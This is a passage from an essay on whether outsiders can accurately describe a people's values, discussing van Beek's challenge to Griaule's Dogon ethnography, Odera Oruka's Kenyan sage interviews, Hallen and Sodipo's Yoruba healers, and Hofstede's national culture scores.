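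Griaule and his colleague Germaine Dieterlen then worked with other men, chiefly Ambara and Yébéné, and obtained a different story. Dieterlen published it in 1965, after Griaule's death, as *Le Renard pâle* ("The Pale Fox"). In this version, the universe grows out of an egg. A rebel named Ogo defiles the earth, Amma turns him into the fox, and the sacrifice and resurrection of a Nommo purify the earth. The sacrifice also creates the stars around Sirius, including a companion that is too faint for the naked eye but that European astronomers already knew about. Dieterlen explained the differences between the two books as successive levels of initiation.

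Griaule and Dieterlen presented these stories as the thought of the Dogon as a whole, though only a few men had told them. Griaule estimated that only about 15 per cent of the people had the deeper knowledge, but he placed it at the core of Dogon public life. Irikefe's distributive view, on which a people can know something through its experts, would allow the stories to count as Dogon thought. For that to hold, there would still have to be experts, and their knowledge would have to leave some trace in what everyone else did.

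### Van Beek in Tireli

Van Beek went to Mali to study how the Dogon survived in a dry landscape where they had long faced slave raids. After a short visit in 1978, he did fieldwork from April 1979 to July 1980 and returned eight times over the next ten years, for one to three months each. He worked partly in Sanga, where he met Griaule's old informants, but mainly in Tireli, a village of 1,800 people at the foot of the cliff. Tireli was close enough to Sanga to share many of its customs but just beyond the usual tourist route. He expected to find that Griaule had largely constructed the creation stories, though he knew that finding them would cause a greater stir than debunking them.

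He spent most of the first year working out his own picture of Dogon religion and, he says, trying to forget Griaule's. He joined a burial society and took part in the rituals. Only after that did he begin mentioning parts of Griaule's account in conversation. He had noticed that the Dogon would rather agree with a guest than correct him, so he first taught his friends that "no" and "I do not know" were excellent answers. To look for myths, he asked how things came to be as they are, collected folktales, and studied the texts that men recite in the ritual language of the masks.

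The villagers knew much of what ethnographers had recorded before the war. They described how their ancestors had migrated from Mande, how a woman found the first masks, and how the sigu, a festival held every sixty years, began. But they had never heard of Ogo or of either creation story. They feared Nommo as a water spirit that drowned people, and did not know him as a creator or redeemer. They read the future in the tracks of the fox, but thought that any animal of the bush knew as much as the fox did. They knew Sirius as the hunter's star, and nobody, not even Griaule's former informants, had understood it to be a double star.

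R. M. A. Bedaux, a Dutch specialist on the region, objected in a comment printed with the article that failing to find something after fifty years does not prove it was never there. He suspected that Dogon society had changed. The objection is fair, but the same villagers still recognised the mask myths Griaule had published in 1938 and the social rules his colleague Denise Paulme had described in 1940. They would have had to forget only the parts that came from Ogotemmêli and Ambara, which could happen if only a few old men had known them. Paulme, however, had met Ambara before the war, and she wrote in 1940 that his information about customs was fairly accurate but that other villagers hardly ever confirmed the interpretations he volunteered.

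Griaule's account also included a vital force, which he called *nyama*. His teacher Marcel Mauss had emphasised *mana*, a supernatural power that ethnographers reported from Melanesia, and Griaule expected to find its equivalent. Van Beek's informants did not recognise *nyama* as Griaule defined it. The nearest word they had was *panga*, which also means muscular strength. An old altar can collect *panga*, but they considered this a nuisance and sometimes a reason to abandon the altar. The British anthropologist Mary Douglas wondered how people without such a concept talked about the power of magic and prayer, which van Beek does not really explain in the article. Still, the people of Tireli, whom he had encouraged to say no, rejected the idea of vital force, whereas Sister Carmela's listeners in Ituri had accepted it with a smile.

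Van Beek proposed a rival profile of Dogon values. He thought that the Dogon cared above all about outward harmony and shame (*dogo*), and that they considered false accusation the worst vice because it makes an innocent person lose face. Jacky Bouju, a French anthropologist who had worked among the Dogon for ten years, agreed and called collective harmony a fundamental value. This profile is also an outsider's, and it may lean towards the views of people who speak in public. Paul Lane, an archaeologist who had worked near Sanga, observed that senior men invoke tradition to justify their position over women and the young, while women arrange their household space in ways that contrast with the image of uniformity. Van Beek's account allows for such differences, since he wrote of *overt* harmony and found old quarrels and suspicions of witchcraft beneath it.

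### Dung beetles and the Bible

People who value harmony and defer to rank often tell a powerful visitor what he wants to hear. Griaule was a white man in a colony, he paid his informants, and he was impatient. He showed them insects, plants, star maps and anatomical models, and expected a name or a meaning for each. He obtained names for 24 kinds of dung beetle this way, including one that keeps to the dung of grey horses. The villagers in Tireli burst out laughing at the distinction between the grey-horse beetle and the white-horse beetle. Van Beek had once prompted a similar response when he asked two men for the simple colour words on a standard chart. They named all 440 colours, competing for the funniest name.

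Van Beek thought that Ogotemmêli and Ambara had done much the same on a grander scale, with materials from Dogon folktales, neighbouring peoples and Christianity. Ambara had attended the Protestant mission since his youth, and his relatives remembered how vividly he told Bible stories. In *Le Renard pâle* the Nommo stands tied to a tree with his arms outstretched, grows thirsty, spits out the water he is offered, dies and rises again. Van Beek suspected that the ideas about Sirius came from Griaule himself, who had studied astronomy in Paris. Amadingué, who had worked with the team at the time, said that Ambara only ever spoke of stars of different "generations", and pointed out two ordinary visible stars near Sirius.

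Van Beek admitted he was speculating about where the pieces of the account came from. He did not accuse anyone of fraud, because he thought Griaule, Dieterlen and, to a considerable extent, their close informants believed in what they had made together. If he is right, several people created the account, including some Dogon, but it did not come from the Dogon as a people.

### The defence from secrecy

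Bouju counted 19 differences between van Beek's findings and Griaule's, and confirmed 17 of them. He had himself gone through Griaule's material with an old priest and several other old men in another village, who were willing to discuss it but recognised none of it. Another commentator, Peter Ian Crawford, asked whether Griaule was wrong because the Dogon said so or because van Beek said they said so. Bouju's experience partly answers this question.

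Douglas raised the harder problem of whom van Beek had consulted, and whether he had sought out experts in medicine and sorcery. She read *Dieu d'eau* as the private reasoning of one brilliant Dogon. But inner circles guard knowledge in other parts of Africa, and she found it more plausible that some Dogon had such knowledge than that none did. Van Beek replied that he had explored both fields and that what he found did not fit Griaule's scheme. The sigu does have initiates, whom older men instruct for three months, but they memorize texts that everybody knows in part. He left the details for a book on Dogon religion, which he was still preparing in 2004.

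Geneviève Calame-Griaule, Griaule's daughter and a linguist of Dogon, answered him in the same journal in December 1991. She wrote that Dogon who are asked this sort of question may say they don't know, or use a stock ironic phrase to dismiss the questioner. Van Beek had quoted elders who asked whether the people who told the creation story had been present at the creation. She thought the elders were brushing him off, not rejecting the story as he had concluded. In her view, such brush-offs explained why his "discoveries" so often matched what ethnographers had learned in the 1930s. Griaule's circle had come to regard that earlier material as surface knowledge, and on that view an uninitiated outsider would get no further.

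Her reading fits the quoted remark at least as well as his does, but it fits the rest of the evidence less well. People who wanted to be rid of van Beek had no need to laugh at the beetles or lose their tempers over "too many damn lies", and they let him learn about sorcery, which they had strong reasons to hide. In *Myth as science fiction, a reply to De Heusch* (1992), van Beek added that men who were still working with Dieterlen also rejected the creation stories and were especially keen to point out the contradictions. But Kogem, a member of the old circle who later presented himself as one of the few full initiates, considered Ogotemmêli's teaching sacred truth, though he never felt at ease with the stories that came through Ambara. Anyone who appeals to the initiates has to explain why they disagreed with each other.

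In 2004 van Beek wrote that Calame-Griaule had made the only real attempt to defend Griaule, but had supplied no new information. He denied her suggestion that he had set out to destroy Griaule. He also wrote that during his fieldwork he kept worrying that he had missed something obvious. Once he lay awake because a villager had called the *kanaga*, a mask with a double cross on top, "the mask of the hand". Griaule had linked this mask to the hand of God at the creation. When van Beek asked, the man said that he didn't know what the phrase meant and had overheard a tour guide from Sanga use it.

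The argument from secrecy is stronger the fewer initiates there were. If 15 per cent of Tireli's 1,800 people (270) had the deeper knowledge, a researcher who talked frankly with 20 villagers picked at random would miss all the initiates only about 4 per cent of the time (0.85 to the power of 20). If the share was 5 per cent, as the critic Dirk Lettens inferred from Griaule's text, he would miss them about 36 per cent of the time. Van Beek improved his chances by seeking out old men and ritual specialists, but he did not publish a list of them, and initiates who kept silent would reduce those chances again. A defender can always claim that there were fewer initiates, but van Beek argued that knowledge hardly anyone shares is a marginal part of the culture, and Griaule had put it at the centre.

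### What members' answers can show

A villager may say he does not recognise an account because it is false, because he lacks specialist knowledge, or because he is hiding what he knows. To tell these apart, a researcher could question specialists separately, in villages that had little contact with one another or with Griaule. If they independently gave the same unusual details, ordinary people's ignorance of the account would be little evidence against it. Griaule's surviving informants failed a small version of this test. When Van Beek asked them about *sigu tolo*, the star that supposedly governs the sigu, some said it was an invisible star and another said it was Venus, but all agreed that they had learned about it from Griaule.

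Courtesy usually makes people agree too readily, so when people as polite as the Dogon refuse to agree, that is some evidence that they really disagree. But courtesy can also lead people to refuse. The people of Tireli were proud to have their own anthropologist after so many had gone to Sanga, and they readily spoke of the "lies of Sanga". A villager who guessed that van Beek had doubts could please him by laughing at Griaule. Mixing in false accounts, as Sister Carmela could have done, would help as long as the interviewer did not know which stories were Griaule's. Researchers who are insiders would need such precautions too. Van Beek mentions a young Dogon scholar whose own data contained nothing like Griaule's revelations, but he thought the scholar was too polite to dismiss an older kinsman's word entirely.

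Dogon people may also have learned the account from Griaule's published work. Tourists gave copies of *Dieu d'eau* to guides in Sanga, who repeated its symbolism to later tourists. In 1989 UNESCO put the escarpment on its World Heritage list, after experts had drawn on the same literature and interviewed Dieterlen. A Dogon cultural association founded in Bamako soon afterwards took seven signs for its logo from one of Griaule's articles, according to Politika. If a guide or association member agrees with the account today, that is therefore weak evidence of what anyone believed in 1946. A researcher would have to trace how each person came by the idea, as van Beek did with the mask, or find it in a record made before Griaule's books appeared.

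An idea that people borrowed may still be their own now. Dogon villagers told van Beek a version of the biblical story of Noah's drunkenness, in which the respectful son became white and rich and the other became poor and Dogon. Both traditionalists and Christians insisted that the story belonged to the *tem*, their own customary lore. People could adopt a flattering profile in the same way. If enough of them read that they prize harmony and start to teach their children to prize it, a profile that was wrong at first may become accurate.

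The most useful evidence about Griaule's 1946 conversations with Ogotemmêli would be Ogotemmêli's own words in Dogon and the questions that prompted them. The French anthropologist Claude Meillassoux, who knew Griaule's circle from the inside, complained that its members published short translated quotations mixed with paraphrase and commentary, so readers could hardly tell the informant's words from the anthropologist's. He had stopped using such material even when it supported his own theories.

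## Odera Oruka's interviews with Kenyan sages

Henry Odera Oruka (1944–1995) tried to publish African thinkers' own words, under their names and with the questions they were answering, which Griaule had not done. He grew up among the Luo of western Kenya, studied philosophy in Sweden and the United States, and returned in 1970 to teach at the University of Nairobi. In 1971, as Gail Presbey recounts in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *African Sage Philosophy*, he harshly reviewed *Sudanese Ethics*, which the Norwegian philosopher Tore Nordenstam had based on interviews with three of his own students, and doubted that interviews could help in ethics at all. He had changed his mind by 1972, when he complained that Tempels and similar writers offered "philosophy without philosophers" and proposed to "start afresh by interviewing sage Africans".

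The project began in 1974. In a statement of purpose that Mosima quotes, Odera Oruka asked whether nobody in traditional Africa really had "the room or mind to think independently". Interviews suit this question well, because one independent thinker is enough to refute the claim that there were none, but they are much less useful for finding out how many people agreed with that thinker.

### Finding and questioning the sages

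Odera Oruka looked for people whose neighbours sought their advice, even on delicate matters. He thought a person's own community was the best judge of who was wise, but he did not accept every nomination, since a community could be mistaken. Stephen Kithanje, one of the sages, said that some people are wise only "in the service of their stomachs". Odera Oruka or an assistant then interviewed each sage in the sage's own language and taped the conversation. The interviewer asked about subjects such as God, death, freedom and the equality of men and women, and challenged the answers, a role Odera Oruka called "provocation". The sage could defend his view, give it up or make a counter-proposal.

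*Sage philosophy* (Odera Oruka, 1990) presents twelve people by name, seven as folk sages and five as philosophic sages, each with a short biography and a photograph. Odera Oruka defines a folk sage as someone who knows the customs and beliefs of his people well and can explain them, but falls back on them when challenged. A philosophic sage knows them equally well, but judges them by reason and recommends only those that pass. Odera Oruka placed the folk sage's thinking at a first order, the beliefs of the culture, and the philosophic sage's at a second order, reflection on those beliefs.

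Odera Oruka's questions about death show how he distinguished folk sages from philosophic ones. Muganda Okwako told him to ask his dead grandfathers, accused him of wanting to cause his death, and refused to say more. Oruka Rang'inya answered cheerfully that death is as good as life, because God uproots some of his plants so that the rest have enough food. Odera Oruka classed Okwako as a folk sage and Rang'inya as a philosophic one. But Okwako's refusal shows only that he would not discuss death with this visitor. Calame-Griaule similarly thought that Dogon elders had brushed van Beek off.

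The folk sages in the book were also more critical than the scheme allows. Presbey notes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that each of the seven disagreed with his or her community about something. Zacharia Nyandere believed that men and women were equal, although he knew that the Luo generally did not. Josiah Osuru said that some Teso take dreams of the dead as proof that the dead live on, and objected that a dream proves nothing. The Kenyan philosopher D. A. Masolo suggests looking at a sage's reasons instead of whether the sage dissents. A sage might, for instance, advise against a ritual because it would endanger someone's health. Osuru seems to pass that test too. If even the folk sages dissented, the case against unanimism is stronger than Odera Oruka claimed, but his division between folk and philosophic sages is harder to defend.

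### Mbuya on Luo communalism

Paul Mbuya Akoko (about 1891–1981) was a Luo paramount chief who had sat in an East African legislature. He believed in both Christianity and Luo traditional religion and had written a book in Luo on Luo customs. Odera Oruka placed him among the philosophic sages and asked what he thought of his people's idea of communalism. Politicians of the time often credited Africans with a tradition of sharing wealth, and Julius Nyerere, the first president of Tanzania, had made that tradition the basis of his socialism.

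Masolo quotes Mbuya's answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *African Sage Philosophy*. Mbuya denied that the Luo had practised communalism in the sense of generously sharing their property. "Their idea of communalism is, I think, of a co-operative nature," he said. A man who owned cattle placed some of them with people who had none, who looked after the animals and had milk to drink. The owner never gave the animals away completely, but in that sense everybody had cattle when one person did.

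Suppose a man owns twenty cows and places two with each of five neighbours who have none. Six households now have milk, but he still owns all twenty cows. A visitor would report that the Luo shared their wealth if he noticed only the milk, and that they did not if he asked who owned the cows. The neighbours depend on the owner for milk, and he depends on them to look after ten of his animals, so he may have placed the cows with them out of generosity or just because he was short of herdsmen.

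Masolo interprets the answer as expressing a morality that takes the welfare of others as a guide to action and aims to narrow the gap between rich and poor. That may be what Mbuya meant, but in the passage Masolo quotes, Mbuya says who kept the cattle and who drank the milk without giving the owners' motives.

The answer is good evidence of Mbuya's own views. He was a Luo elder whose name and career readers can look up, and he rejected a flattering description of his people and gave a more exact one, which he marked as his opinion with "I think". The answer is also some evidence about the Luo, because a former chief who respected their traditions had little reason to play down their generosity. But a chief may see cattle lending from the owners' side. The people who herded other men's cattle might have described it as dependence, or as something the rich owed them. Mbuya was also talking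 about a traditional way of life that he could have known mainly from his youth and his elders, and he didn't say how many owners lent cattle or whether other old men would have agreed with him.

To find out, Odera Oruka would have had to ask borrowers and other elders the same question. He later did something similar in a family planning study for a government population department, interviewing both sages and non-sages and reporting both groups' views.

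Elsewhere in the interviews, Mbuya disagreed with the Luo themselves. He said they had been wrong to think that their God was not the God of other peoples. He argued that many gods would fight and nature would be in chaos, but a dog always gives birth to a dog and not a cat. He also rejected the popular belief that a man is master of the whole homestead, because the woman is in control inside the house. In these answers he reported a common view and then argued against it, whereas on communalism he disputed what the common view had been. He could be right about God even if no other Luo agreed with him, but if no other Luo recognised his account of communalism, that would count against it.

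Some of Mbuya's opinions were plainly his alone. He suggested giving criminals a drug so that they could be reformed while under its influence, which nobody would list as a Luo value. Wairimu Gichohi, one of Odera Oruka's students, objected that drugging people against their will is dehumanising. She also asked why Mbuya assumed that many gods would make trouble. Because Odera Oruka had published Mbuya's words, she could dispute what he himself had said, as Hountondji had wanted readers to be able to do.

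### Hallen and Sodipo's healers

Barry Hallen and J. Olubi Sodipo began their interviews in Nigeria at about the same time, for a different purpose. Between 1974 and 1984 they talked to *onisegun*, Yoruba healers in the Ekiti region whom people consulted about business and family troubles as well as illness. The healers belonged to a professional society with a pledge of secrecy, and they asked to remain anonymous. Hallen and Sodipo considered treating each man as an individual and "potentially eccentric thinker", but decided to combine the answers because they were studying how Yoruba speakers use words.

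They found that the healers used the word usually translated as "know" only for what a person has experienced firsthand. An English speaker who has only read about Waterloo will say she knows that Napoleon lost there, but a Yoruba speaker who followed the healers' usage would not. Hallen wrote that Europeans and Americans who count secondhand reports as knowledge seem "dangerously naïve" by the healers' standard.

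Odera Oruka dismissed the project as "anthropology, not philosophy", because the healers appeared to hold their views by consensus. Hallen replied that nobody can study the ordinary meaning of words without looking for common usage. He describes consulting the healers as arbiters of correct speech rather than for their own beliefs. His reply is sound for language, because speakers can only communicate if they use words in much the same way. A few competent speakers can therefore stand in for the rest, just as one Hindi speaker can tell a linguist that *pal* and *phal* are different words. A healer who used "know" in a way no other Yoruba did would be making a mistake, whereas Mbuya could disagree with his neighbours about God without making any mistake in Luo.

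That authority doesn't extend to values. English speakers know what "chastity" means but disagree widely about whether it is important. Similarly, the Yoruba could all reserve "know" for first-hand experience and still disagree about how much harm repeating a rumour does. The choice of healers is also a problem, because Hallen and Sodipo picked them for being more critically sophisticated than the ordinary people they advised, but then used them as guides to ordinary speech. A linguist who asked only lawyers what "proof" means would probably get a stricter answer than most people would give.

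### Bodunrin's objection and the interviewer's influence

The Nigerian philosopher Peter Bodunrin doubted that Odera Oruka had found any philosophers. In a passage that Hallen quotes, he accepted that some Africans could hold a philosophical conversation. But he counted people as philosophers only if they had reflected on their society's beliefs in an organised and systematic way. He thought the interviews did not show that any of the sages had done so, since an intelligent man might give a professor a good answer to a question he had never considered before and would never consider again. Bodunrin also thought the sages too unlike the Greek philosophers, who had worked in a literate society.

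Odera Oruka answered that Socrates's philosophy existed before Plato wrote it down, and that a philosopher needs only contemporaries who recognise his ability. He argued that the surviving sayings of the earliest Greek philosophers are as simple as those of the sages, and that later commentators raised them to the status of philosophy. These replies address the sages' lack of writing better than their lack of a system. To answer the objection about system, he would have had to show that a sage's views on different subjects formed a coherent whole, but he published only brief comments on the interviews. Mbuya, one of the sages, had written a book on Luo customs that might have helped, but Odera Oruka did not analyse his sages' writings.

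For a profile of Luo values, whether Mbuya deserves the title of philosopher matters less than whether he already held his view of communalism or worked it out in response to the question. Odera Oruka compared his role to that of Socrates, who called himself a midwife to other people's ideas. The Canadian philosopher Bruce Janz objected that questions such as "What is wisdom?" steer a sage towards the abstract definitions that Western philosophers prize. F. Ochieng'-Odhiambo, who wrote his thesis under Odera Oruka, deliberately asked Kenyan sages questions that early Greek philosophers had asked. When he asked for the single most important element, Naftali Ong'alo chose water, as Thales had. Ong'alo had his own reasons, but it was Ochieng'-Odhiambo who had introduced the assumption that one element must be more important than the others.

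Other critics thought the setting was unsuitable. Omedi Ochieng suspected that some sages did not see an interview as an occasion for defending their beliefs against attack. If so, an interviewer can learn little from a poor defence. Azenabor writes in *Odera Oruka's Philosophic Sagacity* that the method makes African philosophy a joint product of traditional and modern philosophers. That seems a fair description of Mbuya's interview, in which a professor chose communalism as the subject and Mbuya decided what to say about cattle. Mbuya might have begun his own profile of the Luo with a different subject.

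### Who counted as a sage

The book's five philosophic sages include Odera Oruka's father, Oruka Rang'inya, and Chaungo Barasa, a young water engineer who had helped conduct the interviews. An outsider looking for sages in western Kenya might have chosen different people, even if both men were wise. Only one of the twelve sages, Peris Njuhi Muthoni, was a woman. Odera Oruka classed her as a folk sage, although she cited medical reasons for welcoming the decline of female circumcision.

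His student Ngungi Kathanga interviewed fifty men and women and judged seven of them to be sages, all Kikuyu men. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he printed the answers of three of the seven on whether the sexes are equal, and all three said that men are superior. These answers don't show what Kikuyu women thought. If most of the people a community considers wise are men, a researcher who relies on its nominations will mostly hear from men.

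Odera Oruka counted people as philosophic sages partly because they were dissatisfied with common beliefs, so the number of critics in that chapter is not evidence of how many there were in Kenya.

### Speaking for the Luo in court

Odera Oruka himself testified in court as an expert on Luo burial in the dispute over where to bury the Nairobi lawyer S. M. Otieno, who died in December 1986. Otieno's widow, Wambui, wanted to bury him near Nairobi. The lecture slides *Oruka on Home Will and Spirits* (2023) relate that his clan, the Umira Kager, wanted to bury him according to Luo custom in his ancestral village, about 300 miles away. Odera Oruka based his expertise on his many interviews with sages.

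Wambui Otieno's lawyer, John Khaminwa, asked Odera Oruka whether some people in traditional society might oppose the customs and want to do things their own way. He replied that "in a traditional communal society there were very few rebels". He had spent more than ten years looking for such people. The reply is strictly consistent with his project, since a few rebels are enough to refute unanimism. But his interviews gave him no basis for saying "very few", because he had never taken a sample, and even his folk sages had dissented about something.

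Some experts in customary law accused Odera Oruka of presenting outdated practices as the timeless truths of the Luo in his testimony. But Ochieng'-Odhiambo thought he had acted as a philosophic sage himself, by recounting his people's traditions and resolving their inconsistencies. Masolo praised him for exposing the widow's lawyers' assumption that "modern" means "Western". The courts ruled for the clan in 1987.

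Oginga Odinga, Kenya's first vice-president, disagreed with many Luo about the case and said that Luo people could be buried anywhere in the country. The Luo had also chosen him as their *ker*, or spiritual and cultural leader, so he had better standing than Odera Oruka to speak for them. Yet anyone who took his statement as a report of Luo beliefs about burial would have been misled.

A critic like Odinga or Mbuya can describe the common view accurately, sometimes better than people who have never questioned it. He has less reason to flatter it, though he may exaggerate how much everyone else agrees in order to make his own dissent stand out. When he states his own beliefs, he normally speaks only for himself. If he holds an office, he may be entitled to recommend a change on the group's behalf, but that doesn't mean the group already values the change. His view may later become the common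 one. Lansana Keita, another critic whom Odera Oruka included in his book, argued that folk wisdom may have come from creative individuals in the past.

W. J. Ndaba questioned whether the lone critic deserves so much admiration. He considered the individual, self-critical thinker a Western ideal, and thought an African perspective would favour the folk sage, who consults others. He cited a Zulu proverb meaning that a single eye does not succeed. If Ndaba is right, Odera Oruka ranked the sages by a value that many of their neighbours did not share. Ndaba still approved of sages who warn their society against closed-mindedness, and a community could want both kinds of adviser.

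### Later reassessments

Oduor, Nyarwath and Owakah, who introduced papers from a 2013 symposium on Odera Oruka in Nairobi, consider his work still pivotal in African philosophy. Mosima is more critical, arguing that Odera Oruka looked for wisdom in statements and neglected practical wisdom, such as that of diviners who help clients through illness and distress. He also thinks Odera Oruka adopted a Western idea of philosophy while trying to defend African thought. Mosima thinks critics have been too hard on ethnophilosophy, because people can share an outlook without being unanimous. Catholic peasants in Cameroon, Italy and Argentina, for example, interpret their religion differently but are all recognisably Catholic. The comparison works for shared belief, but it doesn't settle who may state that belief, because the Luo have no equivalent of the Catholic Church's authority to define doctrine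 when it comes to their values.

Several researchers have also focused on named thinkers but relied less on formal questions. For his book *Philosophising in Mombasa*, Kai Kresse became fluent in Swahili, lived in the city's Old Town and listened to Muslim intellectuals debate with others in their community. Masolo recorded a Luo sage leading a conversation about current problems, which Masolo joined but did not direct. In such settings, a researcher can see which subjects people raise unprompted and whether they accept what the sage tells them. Charles Verharen has proposed questioning people from all parts of a society alongside its sages, which would help show how typical the sages' views are.

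Scholars have also paid more attention to language. Egid (2021) interviewed Ochieng'-Odhiambo about his decades of work in this tradition and added a list of philosophical terms in Dholuo, the Luo language. A similar list would help readers of Mbuya's answer. In the printed English, he says that everybody "ipso facto" had cattle, and the Latin may be his own or a translator's.

Students at Tangaza College in Nairobi, where Odera Oruka once taught the course on sage philosophy, continued to interview sages after his death. In the 1990s they almost always attached transcripts to their reports, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. After about 2000 fewer did, and some referred to their interviews without quoting them.

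## Hofstede's country scores and a survey designed by Chinese scholars

Odera Oruka quoted twelve sages by name but could not say how many of their neighbours agreed with them. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede (1928–2020) used more than 100,000 questionnaires from unnamed respondents to score countries on a few scales, such as how far their people accept unequal power. Trainers teach the scores to staff about to work abroad, and researchers use them often. According to an estimate by Sjoerd Beugelsdijk and Chris Welzel, quoted in Social Science Space, 45 publications a day cite the cross-cultural work of Hofstede and the political scientist Ronald Inglehart.

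### How employees' answers became scores

The questionnaires came from IBM, the American computer company, where Hofstede was working. IBM surveyed the staff of its foreign subsidiaries in two main rounds, around 1968 and 1972. Some questions were about values, such as how important it was to an employee to earn well or have time for family life. By the early 1970s, Hofstede had noticed that the answers to these differed between countries in a stable way.

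In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, Hofstede recalls that he first tried to compare individual employees, as his training in psychology had taught him to do. After "a long struggle" he compared the average answers of whole countries instead, and the data made much more sense. He then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find questions whose averages rose and fell together from one country to the next. In *Culture's Consequences* (1980) he gave 40 countries a score on each of four dimensions. Power distance concerns how a society deals with inequality, and uncertainty avoidance concerns stress in the face of an unknown future. Individualism, as opposed to collectivism, concerns how tightly people belong to families and other close groups. Masculinity, as opposed to femininity, concerns how a society divides emotional roles between men and women.

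Hofstede used his own judgment as well as statistics to draw up this list. Individualism and low power distance came out as a single factor, but he separated them because he thought they were different ideas. He also relied on a 1954 review in which Alex Inkeles and Daniel Levinson had described basic dilemmas that every society faces. The employees had no say in choosing the dimensions. Hofstede also chose the names, one of which others have since changed. KPU's *Dimensional Models of Culture*, a Canadian textbook chapter, gives "motivation towards achievement and success" as the new name for masculinity. Hofstede admitted that there was no single correct set of dimensions and compared the social world to a cake that one can cut in different ways.

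IBM employees are not typical of their countries. Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, answered that he had measured only the *differences* between national cultures, for which any well-matched samples would do. His samples were people who did similar jobs for the same company. Suppose the true national averages on some scale are 70 and 30, and IBM staff score 10 points below their compatriots in both countries. The samples then give 60 and 20, which are both wrong, but the gap of 40 is right. If instead only a Western-educated elite can get a job at IBM in the first country, its staff might score 30 points below their compatriots, while staff in the second country score only 5 below. The samples then give 40 and 25, and the gap shrinks to 15. Matching by job and employer does not rule this out, because the same job can attract very different people in a rich country and a poor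 one.

Hofstede later added ten countries and three regions, which he formed by pooling countries with few respondents. One region, "East Africa", combined Ethiopia, Kenya, Tanzania and Zambia, so the Luo whom Mbuya described share a score with the Amhara of Ethiopia. The IBM respondents in South Africa were white.

### The power distance index

Hofstede calculated power distance from three questions. The first asked how often, in the respondent's experience, employees were afraid to disagree with their managers, on a scale from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom). For the other two, the questionnaire described four types of manager, which EBSCO lists as autocratic, persuasive or paternalistic, consultative, and democratic. Employees said which type they would prefer and which type their own manager was closest to. The formula is:

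PDI = 135 − 25F + M − C

Here F is the average answer to the question about fear, M is the percentage who see their own manager as autocratic or paternalistic, and C is the percentage who would prefer a consultative manager. Golea and Balogh explain that the constant 135 is meant to bring the results between 0 and 100. Malaysia and Slovakia, however, both scored 104. According to Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* (2015), his team later cut both scores to 100 for users who wanted a scale from 0 to 100.

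In one invented country, the average answer about fear is 2.8, 60 per cent of employees see their manager as autocratic or paternalistic, and 45 per cent would prefer a consultative one. Its score is 135 − 70 + 60 − 45 = 80, which is high. In a second invented country, employees are less afraid (3.2), only 50 per cent see their manager as autocratic or paternalistic, and 25 per cent would prefer a consultative one. Its score is also 80 (135 − 80 + 50 − 25). Nobody could tell from the scores that the workplaces and the employees' wishes differ.

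Only C records a preference. F and M record what employees believe goes on around them, so an employee who hates her autocratic manager raises her country's power distance score just as much as one who admires him. Golea and Balogh mistakenly describe both percentages as preferences. Even C is ambiguous. An early version of the questionnaire described the fourth manager as someone who puts decisions to a majority vote. Employees who wanted this manager affected the score in the same way as those who wanted an autocrat, because neither group had chosen the consultative manager. Hofstede treated the two groups alike because he found that employees in the most fearful countries tended to prefer one extreme or the other. But it would be misleading to say that employees who want to vote on decisions accept inequality.

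### Why a country score may describe nobody

Hofstede's dimensions depend on correlations between country averages, and he warned that questions that correlate across countries usually do not correlate across individuals. Suppose that three people in each of three countries rate, from 1 to 7, how much they respect rank at work and at home. In the first country, their pairs of answers are 1 and 3, 2 and 2, and 3 and 1. In the second they are 3 and 5, 4 and 4, and 5 and 3, and in the third 5 and 7, 6 and 6, and 7 and 5. The work and home averages are both 2 in the first country, both 4 in the second and both 6 in the third. These averages correlate perfectly, so a researcher could reasonably combine the two questions into one dimension called "respect for rank". Yet within each country, the people who respect rank more at work respect it less at home.

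Hofstede thought such reversals happen because the members of a society often complement each other. Sociologists call the mistake of applying a society's characteristics to its individual members the "ecological fallacy". Brewer and Venaik (2012), in *On the misuse of national culture dimensions*, complained that researchers and teachers were still making this mistake with Hofstede's scores, and argued that his dimensions "do not exist at the individual level". A manager who learns that Malaysia scores 104 for power distance therefore cannot assume from this that her new Malaysian colleague is afraid of her.

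This also makes it hard to check a profile by asking members of the culture whether they recognise it. A Malaysian knows whether she is afraid of her own manager, but she can't tell from her own experience how the average answer in Malaysia compares with the average in Denmark. Hofstede also held that people learn most of their basic values before the age of ten and remain unaware of many of them, so researchers have to infer them from behaviour, including answers to questionnaires. Tempels had likewise thought that the Bantu could not state their own deepest ideas, but Hofstede, unlike Tempels, published his data and formulas, so anyone who disagreed could redo the calculation.

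### Four conditions for a national character

Hofstede knew that statements about national character had a bad reputation. In *Culture's Consequences*, he set four conditions for a valid one. It must describe rather than judge, be verifiable from more than one independent source, apply to at least a statistical majority of the population, and identify something that distinguishes that population from others.

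"The Dutch criticise their colleagues openly" meets the first condition, but "the Dutch are rude" does not. Tempels's claim about vital force was too vague to distinguish the Bantu from other peoples, and his only evidence that it held for a majority of them was his own impressions.

All four conditions concern accuracy, or the kind of accuracy useful for comparison, rather than authorship or standing. A foreigner who had never spoken to a Dutch person could meet all of them with good statistics, and the independent sources need not be members of the group.

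The fourth condition also excludes some values that members might put first. If people everywhere, including the Dutch, care about their children more than anything else, then love of children is not part of Dutch national character in Hofstede's sense. A Dutch person might still find a profile of her people's values absurd without it.

The third condition is a problem for Hofstede's own scores, because a country's position on a dimension doesn't describe individuals in the way a statement about a majority does. In the first invented country above, 60 per cent of employees said they see their managers as autocratic or paternalistic, so it is true of most of them. You couldn't infer that from the country's score of 80, because another country could reach 80 with a figure of only 40 per cent if its employees were more afraid. Anyone who wants to say what most people in a country value has to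 use the survey answers rather than the index.

### The Chinese Value Survey

Europeans and Americans had written the IBM questions. Michael Harris Bond, a Canadian psychologist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, wondered how far the results depended on this, and organised an international group of researchers called the Chinese Culture Connection to find out. He asked Chinese social scientists in Hong Kong and Taiwan to list, in Chinese, at least ten fundamental values of the Chinese people. The group removed duplicates and added some values from Chinese writings. The final list had 40 values, including filial piety, thrift, moderation, having few desires and a sense of shame. Researchers then translated the list and gave it to university students in 22 countries, usually fifty men and fifty women in each, who rated the importance of each value from 1 to 9.

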